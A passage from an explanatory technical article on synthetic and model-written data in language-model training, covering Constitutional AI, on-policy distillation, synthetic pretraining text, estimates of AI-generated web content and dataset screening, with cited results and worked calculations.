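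One important method, Constitutional AI, came before GPT-4. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 and uses it for its Claude models. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution, with entries such as "Is the answer truthful?" A model then uses the constitution to produce two kinds of data.

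For supervised fine-tuning, the model answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y^0$. A program picks a principle and asks the model to revise its response to follow it, which gives $y^1$. The program repeats this with other principles, and the developer fine-tunes the model on $x$ and the last revision, $y^n$.

For reinforcement learning, a model uses some of the principles to judge which of two responses to a prompt, labelled A and B, is better. With early models, developers compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", but current models usually write out their reasoning before choosing. The choices then train a reward model, as human choices would. The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" comes from this second half of the method, and now covers many methods that have no constitution.

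Constitutional AI was harder to run than it sounds. According to Lambert in Interconnects, Anthropic had to keep the principles similar in length and avoid overlaps, and some principles produced data that made training unstable. He also inferred from Anthropic's papers that these methods didn't really work with models below about 50 billion parameters. If so, they also required a minimum level of ability, but some models had reached it before GPT-4.

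Low prices were a major reason the practice spread. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than $0.01 from a model such as GPT-4o. At those prices, the 100,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues needed for their reward-model experiment would cost $100,000 to $1 million or more from people and under $1,000 from a model. The lower price made such experiments affordable for academic groups.

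Cheap labels have their own errors. Lambert cites studies that found models to be inconsistent judges that prefer their own responses to those of other models. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and model labels as the reverse. The difference matters because more data reduces only the noise. If each of $n$ ratings has a constant bias $b$ and an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of their average is

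$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

A developer with $1,000 to measure how much better one style of response is than another might buy either 1,000 human ratings or 100,000 model ratings. If the human ratings have $\sigma = 2$ and no bias, the typical error is 0.06. If the model ratings have $\sigma = 1$ and a bias of 0.2, the typical error is 0.2, and buying more of them won't reduce it. Selection makes the problem worse, because picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those that the rating model overrates.

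Breaking the judgement into smaller questions leaves less to the judge's taste. In a method called rubrics, a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, and a judge checks a response against them. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and includes softer criteria such as clear organisation and conveying intrigue. Bias has little effect on counting artefacts but can still affect a judgement of intrigue. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning with rubrics has improved models' scientific reasoning and factuality, areas where many prompts have no answer key.

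Developers also combine judges with other checks. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba built the first set of reasoning examples for its Qwen3 models. Alibaba used an older Qwen model to discard prompts that were hard to verify or that the model could answer without reasoning. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote several responses to each remaining prompt. The developers removed responses with wrong answers, obvious guesswork or reasoning that contradicted the final summary. Removing guesswork helps keep out lucky guesses that answer checking alone would let into the training data.

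### Students that start with more knowledge

Student models have improved. Among base models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 scored 66.6% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and Qwen3 scored 76.9% a year later. On competition maths, they scored 20.5% and 60.8% respectively. A stronger student can learn from more of a teacher model's reasoning and will already have learned more of the facts in it.

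It's much less clear that the knowledge mismatch between teacher and student has shrunk, because the teachers have improved too. There is some indirect evidence that it has, since larger base models gained more from ChatGPT's answers, and the largest of DeepSeek-R1's students held up better on TriviaQA than the smaller ones. But neither comparison measured how many of the teacher's facts the student already knew. Of the proposed explanations, this one has the least direct evidence.

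Developers can reduce the mismatch more reliably by choosing a teacher that started from the same base model as the student. The two then share most of their factual knowledge and differ mainly in what the teacher learned in later training. Many recent systems are trained this way, though a shared base model also makes it easier for hidden traits to pass between models.

### Correcting what the student writes

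On-policy distillation changes whose text the student learns from. A training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes what probability it would have given each token.
3. The training program scores each token by comparing the teacher's probability with the student's.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.
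5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

With $q$ for the teacher and $p_\theta$ for the student, as before, the score of the token at position $t$ is

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the score is −3.4. If both give it 0.95, the score is zero. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student, a small Qwen model, treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It hardly penalised the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning with an answer key would have marked the whole response as wrong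 without showing where the mistake was.

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write, $-A_t$ is the reverse KL at that position. The student is therefore minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A developer can estimate this from the one token that the student chose at each position. This estimate takes little compute but is noisy, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

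The student's own text matters because errors compound. Suppose a student that has learned only from a teacher's text makes a mistake at each token with a small probability $\epsilon$. After a mistake, the text no longer resembles anything in its training data, and in the worst case every later token is wrong too. In a response of $L$ tokens, the chance of a mistake is about $\epsilon L$, and it spoils half the response on average. The expected number of wrong tokens is then

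$$\epsilon L \times \frac{L}{2} = \frac{\epsilon L^2}{2}$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens and a mistake rate of one in 10,000, that is 50 wrong tokens. A student that has learned to recover within ten tokens would write about one, and the number would grow in proportion to the response length $L$ rather than $L^2$. Lambert takes this comparison from older work on imitation learning and treats it only as an analogy, since a single token in a language model's response is rarely just right or wrong.

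Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on the 8B version of Qwen3, starting both from a model already fine-tuned on teacher-written text.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning added | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

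The 1,800 hours presumably don't include training the teacher, so the method is a low-compute way to copy an ability that the developer has already trained into another model. Yang and colleagues also report that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let the student solve more problems when given 64 attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, a gain of one problem.

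Alibaba did not test whether more teacher-written text would have done as well. Thinking Machines Lab estimated this in its own replication, where on-policy distillation raised a similar student's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%. It calculated that this took 9 to 30 times less computation than fine-tuning on 2 million prompts would. The lower figure assumes that the teacher's responses already exist, and both figures depend on extrapolating the fine-tuning trend.

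By 2026 developers were using the method to combine several specialists into one model. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for DeepSeek-V4. Xiaomi also combined specialists this way, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the results. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above its best teacher. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information on the web, it rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, below the teacher's 51.7%.

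Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that scores on difficult chat prompts rose from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 training steps, while reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 80.7 after 160 steps. The two methods performed equally well on creative writing. Xiaomi has since extended its method to open-ended tasks that lack a reliable reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training the teachers themselves on synthetic demonstrations for these tasks.

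### When on-policy distillation fails

A student model can do worse with a stronger teacher. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on Xiaomi's method, describes replacing a maths teacher that shared the student's origin with a larger, stronger Qwen model. The student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5% to 45.6%. With a different way of computing the loss, training collapsed and the student scored 0.9%.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled its earlier version back into it. The model lost almost exactly what it had gained. When they instead used a 7B teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell back to the same level. The student evidently learned the teacher's way of reasoning, regardless of the teacher's test score. They also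 found that the teacher's token scores became less reliable further into a long response, which may limit the method for agents that work through many steps, despite the argument about compounding errors.

Students learn almost no factual knowledge from their teachers under the usual loss. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) made artificial facts from 25 random tables, each assigning a digit to every pair of digits, so that the entries could only be memorized. They taught the students 20 of the tables and how to chain lookups. Some teachers then learned the other five tables, while others learned to do branching calculations with the original 20.

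Across four models, students of the second type of teacher solved 79% of branching calculations with structures unseen in training, while a control group distilled from an unimproved teacher solved under 1%. Students of the teachers with new tables answered only 13% of single lookups in those tables correctly, and their working was perfectly formatted but contained wrong numbers.

The direction of the KL divergence made most of the difference. When Tang and Yang switched to the forward KL and still let the student write the text, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for a Qwen model and from 33% to 94% for a Gemma model. A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the student's probability for the right token, $t$ the teacher's, and $D$ the reverse KL at that position. The upward push on the right token's score is proportional to

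$$\text{forward KL: } t - p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse KL: } p\left(D + \log\frac{t}{p}\right)$$

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.99. If the student gives it 0.001, the gradient pushing up that token's logit has size 0.99 under the forward KL and 0.01 under the reverse KL. If the student gives it 0.3, the sizes are 0.69 and 1.14. The reverse KL therefore strengthens right tokens that the student already gives a moderate probability, but has little effect on those it gives almost none.

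The pattern held for real facts. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher model on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it then answered 85% of them correctly. Its student practised on the same questions, but the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. With a maths model as teacher, another student's score on 201 competition problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems.

On-policy distillation avoids part of the danger in Alpaca's recipe because it doesn't train the student to reproduce unfamiliar answers. But it teaches the student to answer "I don't know" only if the teacher does so on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a teacher with extra information can still make the student overconfident.

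Fine-tuning and on-policy distillation can complement each other. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, mixed with general chat data. The model's accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83%, and accuracy on company questions rose to 41%.

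Fine-tuning a model on its own chat responses preserves its behaviour less well than training it with a fixed teacher, which gives it a stable target. The lab found that such fine-tuning made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions, although in theory it should change nothing on average. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts and its old responses no longer match what it would write.

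### Where human data still leads

People still supply the data where models are least reliable. Lambert excludes the hardest reasoning problems when he describes the success of synthetic responses. At Alibaba, people checked the cases where QwQ-32B kept failing. Benchmarks and their correct answers also need human work, because if a model wrote both the questions and the answers, its mistakes could go unnoticed.

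Whether model labels can replace human preference data is more disputed. Academic studies have found model labels about as good for training chat models, and later work gets the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Leading companies nevertheless treat their human preference data as a major advantage, though Lambert notes that nobody has published a study of whether it gives finer control over a product. Nvidia still adds a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback after distillation in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, mainly to improve creative writing and problem-solving that is hard to verify.

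### The dispute over Chinese developers

Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. On September 8, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). Anthropic separately named seven Chinese labs that it said had targeted Claude. At the end of September, OpenAI accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

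China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. In July, Beijing had accused US companies in turn of training their models on Chinese examples, as The Straits Times reported in *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that American developers do openly build on Chinese models. The US company Cursor, for example, made its coding model Composer 2.5 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But downloading an open model is different from distilling a closed one against its owner's terms.

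It's unclear how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes notes that the American accusations don't measure its contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. ByteDance offers a rough comparison. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that this would slow their progress (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). This suggests that distillation helps, but doesn't show how much.

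There are technical reasons to think that distillation explains only part of Chinese developers' progress. Someone who queries a closed model gets text without the full token probabilities, and Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning complete reasoning. On-policy distillation also usually requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. An outsider is therefore mostly limited to fine-tuning on responses, as with Alpaca, and the gains diminish as the dataset grows. This method can still save a developer a great deal of early work. But Alibaba reports that 170 steps of reinforcement learning, using 3,995 problems with checkable answers and no teacher model, raised its largest Qwen3 model from 70.1% to 85.1% on AIME 2024.

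## Model-written text in pretraining, planned and accidental

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, compared with billions for fine-tuning, so developers can't check every passage. Some developers add model-written text on purpose because good web text is running short, but web crawls also pick it up by accident.

### Writing from memory and rewriting a source

A generator can write pretraining text from memory, with only a topic given in the prompt. In the best-known example, Microsoft trained its phi models on model-written "textbooks" together with web text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times as large. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built Cosmopedia the same way, by having the open model Mixtral write more than 39 million textbooks,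 blog posts and stories on a set range of topics.

The alternative is to have the generator rewrite real documents. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a fairly small model turn web pages into clearer prose or question-and-answer pairs, which made pretraining more than three times as fast. Nvidia did this with about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset. *BeyondWeb* reports that rewriting had become the dominant method by 2025, and that the developers of Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 had all said they used it or benefited from it.

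Rewriting a text leaves less room for made-up facts than writing from memory, as an invented example shows. Suppose a local-history page reads: "Pell's Mill burned down in 1871. The family rebuilt it in brick two years later and ground barley there until 1934." A model writing a textbook paragraph about Pell's Mill from memory has to recall these facts. If it never learned them, it will probably produce a plausible date and crop. A model with the page in its prompt can copy the facts into questions and answers, such as "When did Pell's Mill burn down? In 1871. What did the family rebuild it with? Brick." In the notation of Gao's argument about imitation, the missing fact $z$ has become part of the prompt $x$.

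The difference in accuracy between writing from memory and rewriting a source text grows with the number of facts. If a model recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time but copies it correctly 99.5% of the time, a passage with ten facts has a 35% chance of being free of errors when the model writes from memory and a 95% chance when it rewrites a source.

Rewriting can still go wrong. The model might add that flour dust caused the fire, leave out 1934, or write that the family ground barley "from 1871 to 1934", which overlooks the two years without a mill. If the page has the wrong year for the fire, the rewrite repeats the mistake in more authoritative prose. One prompt in *KItCAT* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not remove, alter, or add any factual information." That probably helps, but it isn't a check on the result. Some formats even require the model to invent details, such as a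 number of sacks per day when it turns the page into a maths problem.

*BeyondWeb* compared several datasets by training models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text. The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Synthetic part | 1B model, 1 trillion tokens | 3B model, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 50.7 | 53.5 |
| Cosmopedia, from memory | 52.2 | 55.8 |
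| Web pages as questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| Nemotron-CC, best subset | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| *BeyondWeb* | 57.4 | 60.8 |

Cosmopedia did about as well as simple rewriting, even though it has only 27 billion tokens and training the 1B model took about 15 passes over it. In another of the paper's experiments, plain summaries of web pages matched Cosmopedia, so much of its benefit may come from packing information densely rather than from the generator's own knowledge. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, started from better web pages for its own method than for the simple rewrites, so the bottom row of the table probably overstates its method's advantage. None of these benchmarks was designed to count invented facts. Microsoft's researchers have acknowledged that phi-style data can have weak factual grounding and raise the risk of hallucination.

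### How much rewritten text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when synthetic text helps. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive. Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten as clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The main experiments used training data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic.

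Kang and colleagues measured the loss on held-out English text from 14 other domains and Wikipedia. For models with 1 billion parameters, they fitted the loss after $D$ training tokens with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $E$ is the floor that no amount of such data would get below, and $B$ and $\beta$ set how fast the loss approaches it. The curves came from runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion to within 0.41% on average.

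| Synthetic text | Result when used alone | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | No better than web text | About 30% |
| Questions and answers | No better than web text | About 50% in small runs, about 30% in larger ones |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse than web text | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

Mixing in web text worked much better than training on any synthetic text alone. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. This speedup corresponds to only a small improvement in loss, because the loss curve is nearly flat by then. If $\beta$ were 0.3, halving the remaining distance to the floor would take ten times as much data.

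For textbooks, the share mattered more. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% stayed behind. The advantage of the 33% mixture also seemed to shrink as models grew, so these results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

The 30% figure is only approximate. The finer search that Kang and colleagues describe tried 20% and then 50%, with nothing in between.

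Mixtures may do well partly because each source has gaps. Some tokens common in the test text, including line breaks and Danish and Turkish words, were rare or absent in some of the training sets, which raised the loss. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because pure web text matched the test text most closely and still didn't give the best results.

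### The prompt matters more than the generator's size

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used stronger baselines than unfiltered web text, which is easy to improve on. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, normally half original web text and half rewritten, and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. The web pages came from the high-quality part of FineWeb, a Hugging Face dataset, and Google's 1B Gemma 3 did the rewriting.

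| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, high-quality part, unchanged | 11.8 |
| DCLM, another filtered web dataset | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as a list of common questions | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |

Training on web pages rewritten in clearer prose worked better than training on the original pages, but choosing a better web dataset helped more. Only a few rewriting formats beat the web dataset DCLM by a clear margin, most of them built around questions or worked steps, and Cosmopedia scored just 10.3.

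Part of the gain may come from practice on tasks like those in the benchmarks. With the best generator, the table format raised the score on a short-answer reading test by 18.7 points, but lowered the score on a test of choosing a sensible continuation from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better general data with data that resembles the test. Mixing in original web text restored much of the everyday language ability that models trained only on the structured formats lacked, and the mixture beat synthetic text alone for all four new formats.

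Niklaus and colleagues also found that the best synthetic share was between 60% and 80%, about twice the figure from Kang and colleagues. The results don't necessarily conflict. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts varied text, which favours varied training data, while Niklaus and colleagues measured how well a model answers benchmark questions.

Larger generators brought little benefit. The maths format scored 15.3 with the 1B generator and 14.8 with a 27B one. Kang and colleagues found that an 8B Llama model rewrote text better than a 3B one, but a 70B model was no better than the 8B and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* puts the point of diminishing returns at about 3B. These sizes are far below the GPT-4-class models that Lambert considered necessary for post-training data. Small rewriters probably suffice because they take their facts from the page and so need to know much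 less.

Variety in the generated text seems to matter more than consistent formatting. When Niklaus and colleagues compared generators with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen 3 followed the maths format in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution in only 68% of them. Following the format didn't guarantee correct arithmetic. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored higher on average across the four new formats (16.6 against 14.5). In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, "Problem:", a repetition the researchers call template collapse. Repetition may not be the only reason for the difference in scores, because SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text.

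Rewriting can make use of pages that developers would normally throw away. A model trained only on low-quality FineWeb pages scored 8.8. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote those pages as tutorials and mixed them with high-quality pages, the score was 13.0, better than the 11.8 for high-quality pages alone. However, the quality filter rates educational value, not truth, and rewriting a false page as a tutorial doesn't correct it.

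### Many versions of the same document

Developers who run out of real text can train on it several times or generate several versions of each document. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, studied an extreme case in which they had only 200 million tokens of web text, from 164,000 documents, but as much computing power as they needed to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model on it. They measured the loss on other web text of the same kind, so practice at a benchmark's format couldn't explain an improvement.

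Training repeatedly on the real text, with the best settings found, gave a loss of 3.55. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, and the loss fell steadily to 3.41. Reaching that loss without the rewrites would have taken an estimated 1.48 times as much real text.

Kim and colleagues' main idea was to keep versions of the same document together instead of shuffling them among other documents. They call the result a megadoc and make it in two ways. The first method places all the rewrites of a document in a row, followed by the original. The second cuts the original into pieces and, at each cut, inserts generated reasoning that leads from the earlier text to the later text. With 32 generations per document, the first method was equivalent to having 1.64 times as much real text, and the second 1.80 times. The gain over ordinary rewriting also grew with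 the number of generations. They attribute this mainly to longer training, since megadocs let the model take about five times as many steps before it began to overfit.

Rewriting documents is an inefficient substitute for real text when real text is available. At an average of 708 tokens each, 32 rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens, and they replaced about 96 million real ones. The method makes sense only for a developer who has used up the real text and has computing power to spare.

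The best training runs drew 75% to 90% of their text from the synthetic stream, which also included a copy of each original document. That is far above the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best, probably because the alternative here was training again on the same few documents. The best share depends on how much real text the developer has.

Because the generator was much stronger than the student, some of the gain could have come from ordinary distillation. Kim and colleagues tested this by making the student five times larger. If distillation were the only source of the gain, the larger student should have gained less, but it gained more. This is encouraging, although the larger student was still much smaller than the generator.

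### How much of the web is model-written

Nobody can look up who wrote a web page, so researchers run detectors and have to allow for their mistakes. If a detector flags a share $f$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the model-written ones and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the human ones, the true share is

$$\theta = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applies a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Its main detector, Open Pangram, is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. The researchers estimated how often it wrongly flags human text by running it on pages from before 2022, and how often it misses model-written text by running it on collections known to be model-written. The corrected share of model-written pages for August 2026 is 24% overall, 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages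 with no English, and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages.

The stated margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. The detector caught 72% of model-written texts on an English benchmark but only 36% on a multilingual one. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, yet the study estimates that only 20% of bilingual pages are model-written now. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant as an independent check on English and bilingual pages, but according to the study's own model it is barely better than chance on web pages. In practice, the estimate depends on one detector and the corrections to it.

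A second measurement gives a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran the same detector on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing in 10%. They didn't correct for errors. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Putting these numbers into the formula, with a detection rate of 72%, gives

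$$\theta = \frac{0.10 - 0.01}{0.72 - 0.01} \approx 0.13$$

So detector errors of this size explain little of the gap between 10% and 33%. The larger study counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes many pages that a detector can't judge. It also seems to have used a looser cut-off, since it flagged 4.5% of the older English pages rather than 1%. Until someone scores the same pages both ways, the share for English pages could be anywhere from about a tenth to a third.

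Model-written text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles and counts only those that models mainly wrote. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.1% to 2.0% of articles that recent models had written. Graphite's 2025 version used a single detector with a higher false-positive rate of 4.2%, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

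| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English only, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Significant signs of AI writing | 35% |
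| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted by AI | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Mainly written by AI | 50% |

Graphite used the strictest definition but found the highest share, so the choice of pages must matter a lot. It selected articles and lists with a publication date and special markup for search engines, a type of page that companies often produce in bulk to attract customers. Bestvater and colleagues could date only 10% to 15% of pages, so their 35% also comes from an unusual group.

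Detectors are least reliable for text that a person and a model wrote together. Graphite tested its detectors on articles that models had written in full, not on drafts that people had then edited. Open Pangram flagged 94% of a set of essays and scientific texts that people wrote with a model's help, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The model had typically contributed about three quarters of the words in these texts. None of the web studies measures the share of words that models wrote, which would matter more to someone assembling training data than the share of pages.

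Graphite's estimate of the model-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the share across the whole web keeps rising. Both can be true, because new pages add to an older web that people wrote. But a constant share of new articles doesn't easily explain why the overall increase sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. The model-written share may be rising among other kinds of pages, or site owners may be using models to revise older pages.

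### Whether newer crawls train worse models

In 2024, while building the FineWeb dataset, Hugging Face ran the best-known test of whether model-written text in web crawls makes models worse. It trained small models on individual Common Crawl snapshots and compared their benchmark scores. As a rough measure of model-written text, it counted expressions that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These became much more common in snapshots from 2023 onwards, yet the models trained on the newest snapshots were no worse and possibly slightly better. Hugging Face cautioned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

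This finding of no harm is now out of date, and it is weak evidence about the effect of model text at current levels. FineWeb's newest snapshots were from early 2024, when model text appeared on about 7% of .com pages, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. By August 2026 the share was 29.5%.

A new word count would not be enough to repeat it, because models' habits change. Bestvater and colleagues counted words from a similar list on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The listed words appeared about 26 times per 10,000 words in both the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, while the share of all .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4% over the same two years.

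Snapshots also differ in ways unrelated to model text. Common Crawl changed its crawling policy to fight link spam, for example, and people write about different news and products over time. A cleaner test would train two models on the same snapshot, but for one of them replace the flagged pages with unflagged pages of similar length and subject.

The experiments with planned synthetic text suggest that the effect of model-written text depends on its kind. Rewritten pages helped in moderate amounts, while a large share of textbooks written from memory did harm. Much accidental text is probably closer to the textbooks, and it is usually produced with less care. Developers can limit how much of it gets into training by favouring heavily linked websites. Among the most linked sites, 11.6% of pages contained model text, compared with 27.5% among the least linked. However, this selection also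 loses small sites and the rare subjects they cover.

### Screening a collection before training

Most detectors judge one document at a time. In *SynthSentry* (2026), Myakala, Namburi and colleagues propose a score for a whole collection of unknown origin, which a developer could compute before training. It combines three measurements:

- the variety of words, which tends to shrink in model-written text;
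- how quickly the frequency of short word sequences falls from the common ones to the rare ones, since models tend to underuse rare sequences;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is, because they usually disagree less about text that another model wrote.

The method averages each measurement over the documents, leaving out the most extreme values, and puts the results in a list $f$. It then compares $f$ with the average $\mu$ for text from before language models were common:

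$$s = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f - \mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each measurement varies in human text and how much the measurements vary together. Suppose two of them are each two standard deviations below average. If they are uncorrelated in human text, these two alone give a score of 2.8. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the score is only 2.1, because the second low value partly repeats the first.

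Myakala and colleagues set the threshold for a suspicious score by repeatedly drawing samples from a separate set of human text and choosing the value that about 5% of them would exceed. When they instead took the threshold from the same 15 documents they had used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the method wrongly flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic samples. With separate text, it flagged between 4% and 7% in every field. However, programs generated most of those samples from templates, so real contracts and medical notes might give different results.

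The evidence that the score detects model text is thin. In the main test, each collection had 20 documents, drawn from a handful of clean sentences and six repetitive templates that the researchers wrote by hand. The full score had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of artificial text, but word variety alone reached 0.97. Fluent modern text would be harder to detect by word variety alone, so the other two measurements might help more there. The largest generator in the other tests had only 135 million parameters. Myakala and colleagues haven't yet compared the score with existing detectors such as Binoculars, or tested it on text from models that had themselves trained on model outputs.

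It also takes a lot of computation. Running the three small models, unoptimized, on one processor core took 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens. Running them only on borderline batches cut this by 62%, and graphics processors would presumably cut it much further.

High-scoring text would not necessarily harm a model, and the same measurements could flag the rewritten pages that developers add on purpose. To test whether screening helps, Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on eight invented facts mixed with a large amount of artificial text, with and without removing the highest-scoring batches. The model learned nearly all the facts even with nothing removed, so there was no damage for screening to repair. When they removed 75% of the batches, the method began to delete documents that contained the facts, and the model's recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version of the test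 and from 88% to 63% in the other.

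## How repeated training on model outputs causes collapse

In most of the pretraining experiments above, one model writes text and a second model trains on it. If developers repeat this, with each new model training on the previous one's text, small losses can add up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the result model collapse and describes two stages. In early collapse, the model loses rare content. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. Both can happen even when every model fits its training data perfectly, as two small examples show.

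### A model that only counts

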